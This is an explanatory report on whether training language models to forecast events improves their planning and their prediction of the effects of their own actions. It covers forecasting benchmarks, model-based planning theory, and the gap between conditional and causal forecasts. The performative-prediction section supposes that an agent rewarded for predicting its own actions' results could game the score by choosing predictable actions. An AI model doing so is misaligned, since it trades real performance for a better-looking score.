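# Whether training AI models to forecast events helps them plan and predict the effects of their own actions

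## What is being asked: forecasting events, planning, and predicting one's own effects

Event forecasting means giving probabilities for outcomes the forecaster does not control, such as who will win an election, whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by March, or what a barrel of oil will cost in September. Over the past few years, researchers and start-ups have built forecasting systems on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some also train models to forecast by giving them a question, comparing their probability with what later happened, and rewarding them for coming close. The question is whether a model that gets better at forecasting through this training also gets better at predicting the effects of its own actions and choosing plans.

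People in the field often assume a link between forecasting and planning. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and for AI systems, calls forecasting a key skill "enabling planning, risk assessment, and decision-making". The call for papers for *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, ties forecasting to "reasoning about consequences in the noisy real world". Both are plausible remarks about what forecasting is good for, but neither is evidence that training a model to forecast makes it better at planning or at predicting the effects of its own actions.

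The answer matters because many people propose AI forecasters as tools for better public reasoning. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulation in its sector may develop. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Scott Alexander hopes that such systems could inform AI policy and grantmaking, including the choice of strategies against existential risk. Funders who pay for forecasters for these reasons want to improve institutions' judgment. If the same training also made models better at planning and acting by themselves, funding it would be less safe than it looks, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how much less.

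### Three predictions about one server

Suppose a company runs its online shop on one server and leaves a software agent in charge of it overnight. An agent here is a model that repeatedly takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. If the shop's pages start loading slowly, the agent can restart the server, wait, or wake an engineer.

The shop also depends on an outside provider's network, which sometimes fails. Predicting whether it will fail before six o'clock is event forecasting, because nothing the agent does to its own server affects the provider's equipment. The agent can look up how often the network failed in the past year, read the provider's status page, check for storms, and estimate a probability.

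Predicting what a restart will do is a different task. If a program has slowly filled the server's memory, a restart will clear it. If a disk is dying, the server may not come back. In either case, customers who are halfway through a purchase will lose their baskets. Predicting what follows if a stated action is taken is called action-conditioned prediction. Planning consists of making such predictions for restarting, waiting and waking the engineer, then comparing the expected results before acting. Old logs help with these predictions but need careful reading. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome among cases in which some condition holds, such as how often servers crash again on nights when somebody restarted them. A causal forecast gives the probability of the outcome if the agent deliberately brings the condition about. The two can differ a great deal because engineers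 mostly restart servers that are already in trouble.

The agent also has to predict whether it can finish the repair without help before the shop gets busy at eight. That depends on whether it knows this database, how often it gets stuck, and how long its jobs usually take. Self-prediction is a model's forecast of its own behaviour, success, cost or time on a task. If the agent overrates itself, it will not wake the engineer, and the shop will still be down at eight.

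All of these predictions can be stated as probabilities and later checked against the facts, which is the main reason to expect some common skill. But habits that help with one kind may not help with another. In its published instructions, Metaculus tells its in-house forecasting bots to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for "no" and "yes", and to remember that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. Leaning towards the status quo makes sense when predicting the provider's network but not when predicting the effect of a restart, since the purpose of a restart is to end the status quo.

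An accurate probability may also not be enough to act on. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that every decision contains an implicit forecast, but that decision makers can rarely do much with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. The agent may correctly put the chance of a network failure at 20% and still not know whether to restart the server.

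### Policies, world models and reinforcement learning

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In current systems the policy is usually a language model that reads the record so far (the alert, the commands already run, their output) and produces the next command. A world model predicts what an environment will do next, given its state and an action. For example, if a server's memory is 97% full and the action is "restart", the world model might predict that the server will be back online in three minutes with memory at 20%. The agent can predict several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back into the world model. A sequence of steps, predicted or actual, is called a rollout. Some agents have a separate world model, while others have at most an implicit one inside the policy, and an agent can do quite well by habit with hardly any world model. In reinforcement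 learning, the model tries something, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When developers train an agent this way, the behaviour is a series of actions and the reward might depend on whether the shop is running again. In outcome-based reinforcement learning for forecasting, the behaviour is a stated probability and the reward depends on what later happened. The forecast has no effect on the event, so this training includes no cases in which the model's own choice changed the outcome it was predicting.

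### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the agent gives the network a 20% chance of failing and it fails, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the network does not fail, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. Somebody who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25.

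The score is suitable as a training reward because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. With a true chance of 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, while 0% scores 0.20 and 50% scores 0.25. Because the first term remains, even a perfect forecaster cannot reach zero on events that are uncertain by nature.

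The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best language model of October 2025 a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, the institute's running test of AI forecasters, now uses a rescaled version, the Brier Index. According to Epoch AI, the index adjusts for question difficulty and runs from 0% (maximally wrong) through 50% (an uninformed guess) to 100% (perfect). It appears to be roughly one minus the square root of the Brier score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) lists the best AI entrant on one class of questions at a Brier score of about 0.059 and an index of 75.8, close to the 75.7 that this formula gives.

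Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a network fails on 10 of 100 nights, a forecaster who says 10% every night has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.09. Suppose a second forecaster says 40% on 20 stormy nights, 8 of which bring a failure, and 2.5% on the 80 calm nights, 2 of which do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.0675, because the forecasts separate risky nights from safe ones. That makes them much more useful to an agent deciding when to have an engineer on call.

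### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

On short-range questions about events, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters, though every comparison has some weakness. ForecastBench combines "market" questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus with "dataset" questions that software generates from time series such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has a further model weigh their reasoning. A test of the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters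 are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data don't show that either is more accurate. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which is less surprising because looking up a lot of data and working out base rates helps with those questions.

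The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, though it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares a changing field of AI systems with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the objection is correct as far as it goes, and the institute lists the problem among its caveats. A second difficulty is that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores as of 11 August. Among forecasters with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for testing 527 forecasters at once. Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest. A good market score may therefore largely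 reflect the judgment to leave a good price unchanged.

Metaculus avoids both problems by giving its Pro Forecasters, paid human forecasters with proven records, the same live questions as the bots and hiding their answers from the bots. It then compares a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 shared questions (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest score, −0.26, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still have an edge, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The near-tie also applies only to the ten best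 bots, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament, has attracted more press than the matched comparison with the Pros but is weaker evidence. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth, according to an Economist report carried by the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winner and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months. A season also has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the result, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

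These results all concern ordinary event questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around November 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Near and far transfer

AI forecasting and AI agents have both improved quickly, but this doesn't show that better forecasting leads to better action. The Hindustan Times article attributes much of the gain in forecasting to a handful of companies spending huge sums on larger language models, and Astral Codex Ten puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. Bigger and better models would improve at both skills even if training on one did nothing for the other. Studies therefore need to measure transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by training on a different task.

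Near transfer is improvement on new forecasting questions or formats. For example, a model trained on yes-or-no questions about elections might get better at estimating next month's oil price. Far transfer is improvement at acting. For example, the same training might make the model better at deciding whether to restart a server and at carrying out the repair. Near transfer is useful to people who sell forecasts, but it is weak evidence of far transfer, because a model could become very good at predicting elections and still be bad at dealing with a failing disk.

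A clean test of far transfer would start with three copies of one model. The first would get outcome-based reinforcement learning only on event forecasting. The second would get the same amount of training with the same articles and search tools, but on a task without forecasting, such as answering factual questions about the articles. The third would get no further training. The experimenters would then give all three copies the same agent tasks, with the same tools and instructions. For example, the copies could try to fix a few hundred simulated servers. The experimenters could reset each server to the same faulty state, so they would know what happens after restarting it and after waiting. They would record how often each copy fixes the fault and how well it predicts the effect of each action.

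The second copy is needed because modern forecasting systems are already simple agents that search the web, read pages and decide what to look up next. Practicing forecasting therefore also gives a model practice at searching, and better searching alone may help it fix more servers. If the first two copies improve equally over the third, the cause is the extra practice in general. The results support an effect of forecasting itself only if the first copy outperforms the second. The experimenters would also have to check that the first copy became a better forecaster, since otherwise a failure to find transfer would mean nothing, and repeat the training several times, because reinforcement learning results vary from run to run.

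No published study appears to have made this comparison. The closest experiments each cover part of it. Some train models to forecast events and test them on other prediction or reasoning tasks. Others train models to predict the results of actions and then test them as agents.

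## Theory: when better predictions lead to better plans

There is no direct experiment to rely on, so we start with theory. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades, namely how well an agent can plan with an imperfect world model. Their results support a link between predicting and planning. But they concern predictions about the effects of the agent's own actions, and the link is weak enough that a more accurate model can lead to a worse choice.

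### The planning loop

An agent that plans with a world model proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, scores those results against its goal, carries out the best action, observes what happens and then plans again. For the slow online shop, the world model might predict that a restart has an 80% chance of working, in which case the shop loses £100 in lost baskets. If the restart fails, the shop stays down until morning and loses £1,000. The expected cost of restarting is 0.8 × £100 + 0.2 × £1,000 = £280. If waking the engineer would cost £350 and waiting would cost £500, the agent restarts. If the memory then fills up again within ten minutes, a one-off fault is less likely, so the agent predicts and scores its options again, and waking the engineer may now be cheapest.

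Control engineers call this model-predictive control. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language agents. The agent proposes several actions, a language model predicts the text the agent would see after each one, and an evaluator scores each predicted result from 0 to 100, with lower scores being better. A formula turns the scores into weights, so that scores of 20, 30 and 60 become weights of about 72%, 27% and 1%. A final controller uses the weights to choose one action, which may be a new one. A single model can also do all of this. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to write a short predicted rollout and an estimate of its chance of success before it acts.

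Better prediction fixes only some of the ways the loop can fail. Lu, Gao and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much worse the agent's action can be than the best one available. The bound is the sum of four terms, which account for good actions the agent never proposed, errors in the predicted costs, a controller that doesn't follow good guidance, and the weight the formula leaves on inferior options. More accurate forecasts shrink the second term, but they don't help an agent that never proposes a useful action, such as checking the disk.

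### How one-step errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, is the best theoretical reason to expect better predictions to lead to better plans. If a world model's one-step predictions are close enough to the truth, every policy does about as well in the real environment as it does in the model. An agent can then choose a plan by testing the options in the model.

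The accuracy a model needs depends on the length of the plan. Let ε be the largest error the model makes, at any single step, in the probability of any set of next states, and let H be the number of steps. The model's rollout and the real one can be paired so that, at each step, they diverge with probability at most ε. They then match to the end with probability at least (1 − ε)^H, so the model's estimate of the plan's chance of success can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. With ε at 1%, that is about 10 percentage points for a plan of 10 steps, 39 for 50 steps and 63 for 100.

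The limit grows faster if the agent earns points at every step, because an early divergence can make the predicted rewards wrong at every later step. With up to one point per step, the error in the total is at most the sum of 1 − (1 − ε)^t for t from 1 to H. When ε is 1%, this limit is about 0.5 of a possible 10 points over 10 steps, and about 37 of a possible 100 over 100 steps.

If an agent's estimate of each plan's value is off by at most E, the plan it rates highest is at most 2E worse than the best plan, because the agent may overrate the chosen plan by E and underrate the best one by E.

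All of this is a worst case. Errors in a real model often cancel, and an agent that replans after every step never has to rely on an entire 100-step rollout. But replanning helps less when a step can't be undone, and the agent still has to predict distant consequences to choose its first step.

A more serious limitation is that a model trained on one policy's behaviour may have to evaluate a different policy. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) quotes a later version of the lemma for this case. Its limit on the error has two parts, one that depends on the model's accuracy on the old data and one that depends on how far the new policy departs from the old one. Both grow with the square of the planning horizon. Even a model with perfect accuracy on the old data therefore comes with no useful guarantee for a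 plan that nobody tried, yet the usual reason for planning is to find something better than what was done before. Wei and colleagues add that in complex environments the first part may not vanish even with unlimited data, because the model may be too small or of the wrong form.

The lemma is even less useful for event forecasting, because it assumes that the model accurately predicts what follows from each action in each state. The lemma gives no reason to think that learning to predict oil prices and elections makes a model accurate about the effects of actions on servers.

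### Accuracy matters where it changes the choice

Suppose an agent has two plans for the repair, with true success rates of 0.60 and 0.55. Forecaster A estimates 0.40 and 0.35, and Forecaster B estimates 0.56 and 0.58.

| | First plan (true rate 0.60) | Second plan (true rate 0.55) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.284 | First |
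| Forecaster B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.245 | Second |

B is a much better forecaster than A. Its errors on the two plans are 0.04 and 0.03, while A's are both 0.20, and B's Brier score is close to the 0.244 that a perfect forecaster would get. But an agent that relies on B picks the worse plan, which lowers its chance of success by five percentage points. A's errors are the same for both plans, so they cancel when the agent compares them. To choose between two plans, an agent only needs to predict which is more likely to succeed, and the Brier score does not measure that.

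B becomes the better adviser if the agent has a third option, waking an engineer who is known to succeed half the time. A's highest forecast for a plan is 0.40, so the agent wakes the engineer and gets 0.50, although one of the plans would have given it 0.60. With B's forecasts, it chooses the second plan and gets 0.55. Errors shared by all the plans don't affect how the agent ranks them, but they do harm when it compares the plans with something it knows from elsewhere, such as a price, a deadline or the option of asking for help.

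Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A world model is trained to predict the next state accurately, but the agent using it is judged by the reward it earns, and improving one does not guarantee improving the other. They compared models' predictive accuracy with the reward an agent earned by planning with them, using 1,000 models for a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart and 2,400 for one of making a two-legged robot run. More accurate models tended to lead to higher reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the whole range of possible states.

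In a second experiment, they took one of the pole-balancing models, which earned a reward of 176, and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the accuracy. By changing only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, they cut the reward to 98 while the accuracy rose slightly. The altered model planned almost the same movements as before, except at one moment, when a small error ruined the run.

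This result came from a search for bad models, so it shows what is possible rather than what normally happens. The comparison across thousands of ordinary models is better evidence about normal training, and even there the link held on expert data. None of this contradicts the simulation lemma, which guarantees good plans when a model's errors are small everywhere. In practice, some errors are large, and the model with the smallest average error may make more harmful errors than another model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a model with limited capacity that predicts video images. It may use that capacity on the background, which fills most of the picture, and neglect the small moving object that the agent has to control.

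Researchers have pursued value equivalence more than any other remedy. Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out the idea in 2020. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward. Two models are value-equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always give the same sum of expected immediate reward and expected value of the next state. Their other predictions may differ. A model of the shop's server could get every line of the log files wrong and still be value-equivalent to the real server, if it correctly predicted when the shop is open and what each action costs.

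The same idea applies to a single probability. Suppose it costs £50 to have an engineer on call, and a network failure without one costs £400. Having the engineer on call is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 12.5%. When the true chance is 30%, moving the forecast from 20% to 30% improves the expected Brier score by 0.01, but the agent has the engineer on call either way. When the true chance is 15%, moving the forecast from 10% to 15% improves the score by only 0.0025, but the agent now makes the right decision and saves £10 on average. Training on the Brier score therefore gives four times as much credit for the improvement that doesn't affect the decision.

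The weakness of value equivalence is that someone has to know in advance which policies and values matter. A model fitted to keeping the shop open may be badly wrong about customers' baskets, which becomes a problem if the owner later decides to protect the baskets. Grimm and colleagues proved that as the set of policies and value functions grows, fewer models are value equivalent, until only the true one is left. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which a model that fits only the agent's current behaviour is tolerable while the task stays the same but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes.

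Lambert and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried a remedy, giving more weight in training to states near the best possible run. It helped when data were scarce. But agents did worse when the training data lay too close to the ideal run, because the model was useless once the agent strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best run beforehand, and finding that run is much of the reason for training a model. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) instead train the model and the policy together on one objective, a lower bound on the agent's expected reward. They report results similar to those of earlier methods, and better ones on some tasks that need a lot of exploration.

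Researchers still don't know how much the mismatch matters in general. Wei and colleagues, whose survey covers 46 papers that propose solutions and shares two authors with the 2020 paper, call the relationship between model learning and policy optimization "highly nuanced". They note that learning from one-step transitions is optimal in theory if the agent also tracks its uncertainty about the model, but this is usually impractical. When an event-forecasting model lowers its average Brier score over thousands of assorted questions, it improves on a measure that gives no special weight to the predictions a particular agent's choices depend on.

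### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value will also tend to overestimate that plan's value. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose an agent has ten plans with the same true value, and its prediction for each is off by an independent random amount, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. No single prediction is biased, but the plan with the highest prediction is the one with the highest error, so on average the agent expects about 1.54 more than it will get. The overestimate grows with the number of plans, from 0.56 with two to 2.51 with a hundred.

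In this example the agent loses nothing, since all ten plans are equally good. It loses when some predictions are noisier than others. Suppose the tenth plan is better by 0.5 and the agent knows its value exactly, while the other nine remain as they were. At least one of the nine will look better than the tenth about 96% of the time, so the agent will nearly always pick a plan it understands poorly over the best one. The curse also hurts an agent that must decide whether to act at all, because the best of many plans looks attractive even when all of them are worse than waiting.

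The same problem is larger in long searches through a learned model. Wei and colleagues describe how policies exploit the model's errors, drifting towards states that the model wrongly predicts will be rewarding. Researchers have also measured the overrating of chosen plans in the board game Diplomacy.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each prediction as evidence and moving it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of similar plans typically vary as much as the prediction errors do, the agent should move each prediction halfway to the average for those plans. If the predictions are mostly noise, it should move them nearly all the way. With the right prior expectation, this adjustment stops the winning plan from being overrated on average. It leaves the ranking of plans unchanged when all the predictions are equally noisy, but when some are noisier than others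 the ranking can change too, and the agent stops favouring the plans it knows least about. The right prior expectation is hard to find, particularly for plans unlike any that came before.

Here theory gives some support to the idea that forecasting practice could help with planning. When striking evidence suggests an extreme probability, good event forecasters move their estimate back towards the base rate, and training on the Brier score rewards this. If a model carried the habit over to predictions about its own plans, it would overrate the plans it chooses by less. In the ideal case, where each probability is the average outcome given everything the model knows, including its predictions for the rival plans, the optimizer's curse disappears.

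Training on event questions does not give a model practice with the selection that causes the optimizer's curse. The questions come from outside, whatever probabilities the model would assign to them. A planner selects options because its own predictions favour them, and it may do so hundreds of times in a long search. A model could therefore be well calibrated on ordinary questions and still be badly overconfident about the plan it selects. How much it should lower its estimate for that plan also depends on how noisy its predictions are, and the noise may differ between predictions about elections and predictions about servers.

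### Capable agents must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from an agent's ability to achieve goals rather than its ability to predict. People often cite their theorem as proof that prediction and action go together. It assumes a simplified environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that never change. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its depth. An agent counts as general if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate.

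By the theorem, anyone who watches such an agent pursue different goals can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from its choices. If p is the true probability that an action leads to a given state, the estimate is off by at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the goal depth and δ is the agent's failure rate. For p = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, that is about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate models, even if they fail quite often.

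The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a restart works 70% of the time, and the agent's goal is to restart the server 20 times and end up with either at most k successes or more than k. Its first action commits it to one side. If k is 5, a competent agent bets on more than 5. If k is 18, it bets on at most 18. The agent switches sides when k reaches 14, which reveals its estimate of 14/20, or 0.7, without it having to state a probability.

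Agents that care only about the immediate result are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it chooses perfectly. To choose a single step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Like forecaster A, it can know this without knowing how likely any action is to work.

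Real agents are seldom this dependable, since they do well on some goals and fail completely on others. Richens and colleagues tested their method on such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It still recovered a good model as long as the agents' average performance on long goals was high. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a version of the result that requires only good average performance and allows the agent to act partly at random.

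Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend this objection in *World Models in Pieces*. They prove that, whatever failure rate is allowed, an imperfect agent that chooses by the current state alone will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal. This does not refute Richens and colleagues, who fix the maximum depth in advance, and it does not directly cover language agents, which keep a record of what they have done. But it suggests that real agents are competent at some parts of a task and not others. In a web shopping task, for example, success may depend on logging in and submitting the checkout form, and the agent can be wrong about most other pages. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time. Their guarantee is tighter, about 0.03 in the restart example with 100 trials and a 10% failure rate. However, the published procedure needs a reference value for the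 transition probability, so it is better suited to confirming what an agent knows than to discovering it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, but a server agent does not see the failing disk. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to hidden states. Nayebi finds that when an agent sees only part of the state, good performance does not reveal the true transition probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations. The two results are compatible because they use different goals. Cifuentes defines goals by the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. He concedes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Nayebi's conclusion seems more useful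 for real agents, which must be able to predict whatever their tasks test but need not model the rest.

These results show that general competence requires a world model, but not that teaching an AI model to predict will make it act well. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that an agent with a good world model could still perform badly because it plans badly.

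The converse holds under ideal conditions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that an agent with a perfect world model could act optimally by looking up the outcome of every possible action and choosing the best, if the computation were feasible. Actual training provides neither a perfect model nor unlimited computation. Event forecasting also doesn't train the kind of predictions the theorem is about, which are conditioned on the agent's actions.

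## Theory and tests: forecasting what will happen versus what one will cause

Forecasters also answer conditional questions, such as whether the economy will shrink if the opposition wins the election. The condition can also be an action, as in whether the shop will go down tonight if the agent restarts the server. Such questions look closer to what a planner needs, but a forecaster can answer them perfectly and still give terrible advice about which action to take.

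### A perfect forecast that misleads

Suppose the online shop has years of logs from the time when human operators looked after the server. The server has a fault on 10% of nights. The operators restart it on 90% of the nights with a fault and on 5% of the others, as a precaution or by mistake. During a fault, a restart lowers the risk of an outage from 80% to 50%. On other nights it does slight harm, raising the risk from 2% to 5%. Over 1,000 nights, the logs would on average contain these cases:

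| | Nights | Outages |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, restart | 90 | 45 |
| Fault, no restart | 10 | 8 |
| No fault, restart | 45 | 2.25 |
| No fault, no restart | 855 | 17.1 |

Outages follow 47.25 of the 135 restarts (35%) and occur on 25.1 of the 865 nights without a restart (2.9%). If the logs record restarts and outages but not faults, a forecaster who answers 35% and 2.9% gets the best possible Brier score. An agent that uses those forecasts to decide whether to restart the server will never restart it. It will then have 98 outages per 1,000 nights, compared with about 72 under the operators and 68 if the server were restarted only during faults.

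The comparison in the logs is misleading because two-thirds of the restarts happened on nights with a fault. If the agent restarted at random, it would have an outage on 9.5% of the nights when it restarted and 9.8% of the nights when it didn't, so restarting at random is slightly better than never restarting.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this the difference between seeing and doing. He writes P(outage | restart) for the chance of an outage given that one sees a restart, and P(outage | do(restart)) for the chance if one causes the restart. Seeing a restart is evidence that the operators found a fault, but if someone decides on a restart without looking at the server, the chance of a fault stays at 10%. The causal forecast is therefore 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%. The conditional forecast combines the same two risks but gives the fault a weight of two-thirds.

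The problem disappears if the forecaster can see the fault. In the logs for nights with a fault, outages followed 50% of the time when operators restarted and 80% of the time when they didn't, and restarting does lower the chance of an outage from 80% to 50% on those nights. In general, the outcome rates observed after an action match the rates that taking the action would produce, once the forecaster accounts for everything that influenced both the operators' choice and the outcome. If the operators also restarted whenever they heard the disk clicking, and nobody logged the noise, the figures for nights with a fault would be misleading too.

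The logs must also contain both choices. The operators left a fault alone on only about 10 nights in 1,000, so the estimate of 80% rests on few cases. If they had always restarted during faults, there would be no estimate. Similarly, records of games such as Diplomacy don't show what would have followed from moves that nobody made.

Training a language agent on its own records rewards causal predictions, at least for the kinds of commands it sometimes tries. The agent chooses each command based on the text in front of it, plus some randomness in how the model picks its words, so a predictor that reads the same text misses nothing that influenced both the choice and the result. Training on records of human operators may not reward causal predictions, because people act on things they never write down.

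Conditional questions about world events are more like the human operators' logs. A trainer can score a forecast of what happens if the opposition wins only when the opposition does win, so the reward favours the conditional forecast over the causal one. If a trainer built questions from the shop's logs, a model that gave the causal answer, 9.5%, for nights with a restart would get an expected Brier score of 0.293. A model that gave the conditional forecast, 35%, would get 0.228, and lower is better. Outcome-based reinforcement learning on these questions would therefore train the model not to give the causal answer, which is the one the agent needs.

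This problem also arises outside made-up examples. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a possible US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI models. The model put the chance of an AI-caused event with over a billion dollars in damages at about 62% if the law passed before the end of 2026 and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would pass it only after some great shock, which would also make large damages likely. A policymaker might misread the forecast as evidence that a pause causes disasters. The article says the model's answer is well reasoned but addresses the wrong question.

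### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also affect the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. Their main example is a bank that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. If the bank predicts a high risk, it charges a high interest rate, which makes it harder for the customer to repay. They also connect the idea to Pearl's work, since deploying a predictive model is itself an intervention in the world that the model predicts.

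A forecast that influences its own outcome undermines the main virtue of the Brier score. In one of their examples, a coin's chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points added to the forecast. If the forecast is 60%, heads comes up 62% of the time. A forecast of 62.5% is exactly right, because it makes the chance 62.5%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, meaning that the forecaster has no reason to change it after seeing the results it produces.

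But the stable forecast doesn't get the best expected Brier score. It gets 0.2344, while a forecast of 66.7% gets 0.2333, even though the chance of heads is then only 63.3%. When forecasters can't influence an event, they get the best expected score by stating its true probability. Here the forecaster can do better by exaggerating, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable. An agent rewarded for predicting the results of its own actions could similarly raise its score by choosing actions with predictable results.

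Retraining on new data often leads to a stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the world reacts weakly enough to changes in the model and the scoring rule meets some technical conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to any algorithm that, in the long run, does about as well on average as the best fixed model would have done on the same data.

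However, a stable forecast can be accurate even when the outcome is worse than it could have been. The bank might charge every risky applicant a high rate and correctly predict that 30% will default, without finding out that a lower rate would have cut defaults to 15%. Its records contain no lower-rate loans to risky applicants, and its accurate predictions give it no reason to try one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable models settle on the model with the highest expected loss.

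An agent regularly faces this kind of problem. If it predicts that it can't repair the database and so wakes the engineer, it never finds out whether it could have repaired it. Ordinary event questions give hardly any practice with this. Training often uses questions about past events, and forecasts of future events usually go to a scoring program, with nobody acting on them. A widely read forecast of an election or a share price could have some effect on the outcome, but the effect of one forecast would normally be too small for the model to learn from.

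### Tests on conditional and causal questions

Few researchers have directly tested language models on these distinctions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, but this finding is known mainly through Astral Codex Ten, which gives no figures. It reports that the models seemed not to fully understand the conditional questions. The experts it spoke to expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but they would not guess how the systems compare with an average smart person. The institute was working on a better measurement in late 2026.

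Even a good score on conditional questions would not show how well models make causal forecasts, because we can observe only one course of history. The institute gets around this with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which players build cities, collect taxes and fight wars over hundreds of turns. An experimenter can load a saved game, change one thing, play on, and compare the result with the unchanged game. Astral Codex Ten describes this work without naming it. It is almost certainly *ForecastBench-Sim*, a benchmark published by three of the institute's researchers (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), since the organisation, the game and the method of altering saved games all match.

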